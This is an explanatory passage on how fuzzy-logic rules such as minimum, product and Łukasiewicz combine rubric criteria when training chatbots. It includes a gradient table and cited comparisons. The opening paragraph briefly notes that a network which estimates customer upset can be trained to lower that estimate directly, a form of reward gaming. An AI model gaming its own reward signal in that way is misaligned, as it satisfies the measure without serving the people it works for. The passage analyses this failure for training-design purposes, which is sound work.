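Researchers ran into this problem with conditionals before anyone used rubrics to train chatbots. They were training neural networks partly on logical rules, by giving each rule a degree of truth and adjusting the network to raise it. The adjustment follows the gradient, which measures how much the result would change with a small change in each input. In such a system, the network itself may estimate how upset the customer is, so training can directly lower that estimate.

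Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen compared many fuzzy operators for this purpose in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2022). They found that some of the best-known operators were highly unsuitable, and that conditionals often produced a much larger gradient for one of their two parts than for the other. The combinations that worked best in their experiments did not obey the usual laws of logic.

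The minimum is a reasonable combining rule, but it can be a poor guide for learning. Suppose a reply is brief to degree 0.3, polite to degree 0.6 and accurate to degree 0.9. The last three columns give the gradient for each condition.

| Rule | Combined degree | Brief | Polite | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
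| Mean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the minimum, the network learns only to be briefer, and a slight loss of accuracy doesn't lower the reward. If its estimate of brevity is wrong, everything the network learns from this reply corrects the wrong thing. Under the product, improving the weakest condition also raises the reward most, but improving the others raises it too. The Łukasiewicz rule gives this reply 0 and would still give 0 after any small change, so the network learns nothing from it.

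GRPO only compares finished scores and doesn't follow gradients through the combining rule, so it can learn from a minimum or from yes-or-no verdicts. Different answers may also have different weakest conditions, so the model can learn about more than one condition from the same group of answers. Flat regions still cause trouble, but in the form of tied scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into one group and found that in about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer received the same reward.

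The product also did best in a 2026 comparison, on the narrower task of combining the support from a criterion's prerequisites in the dependency graph. It led to an average benchmark score of 72.6, compared with 70.5 for the geometric mean, 69.4 for the ordinary mean and 68.8 for the highest single value. Only 30% of the dependent criteria had more than one prerequisite, and the comparison did not include the minimum or the Łukasiewicz rule.
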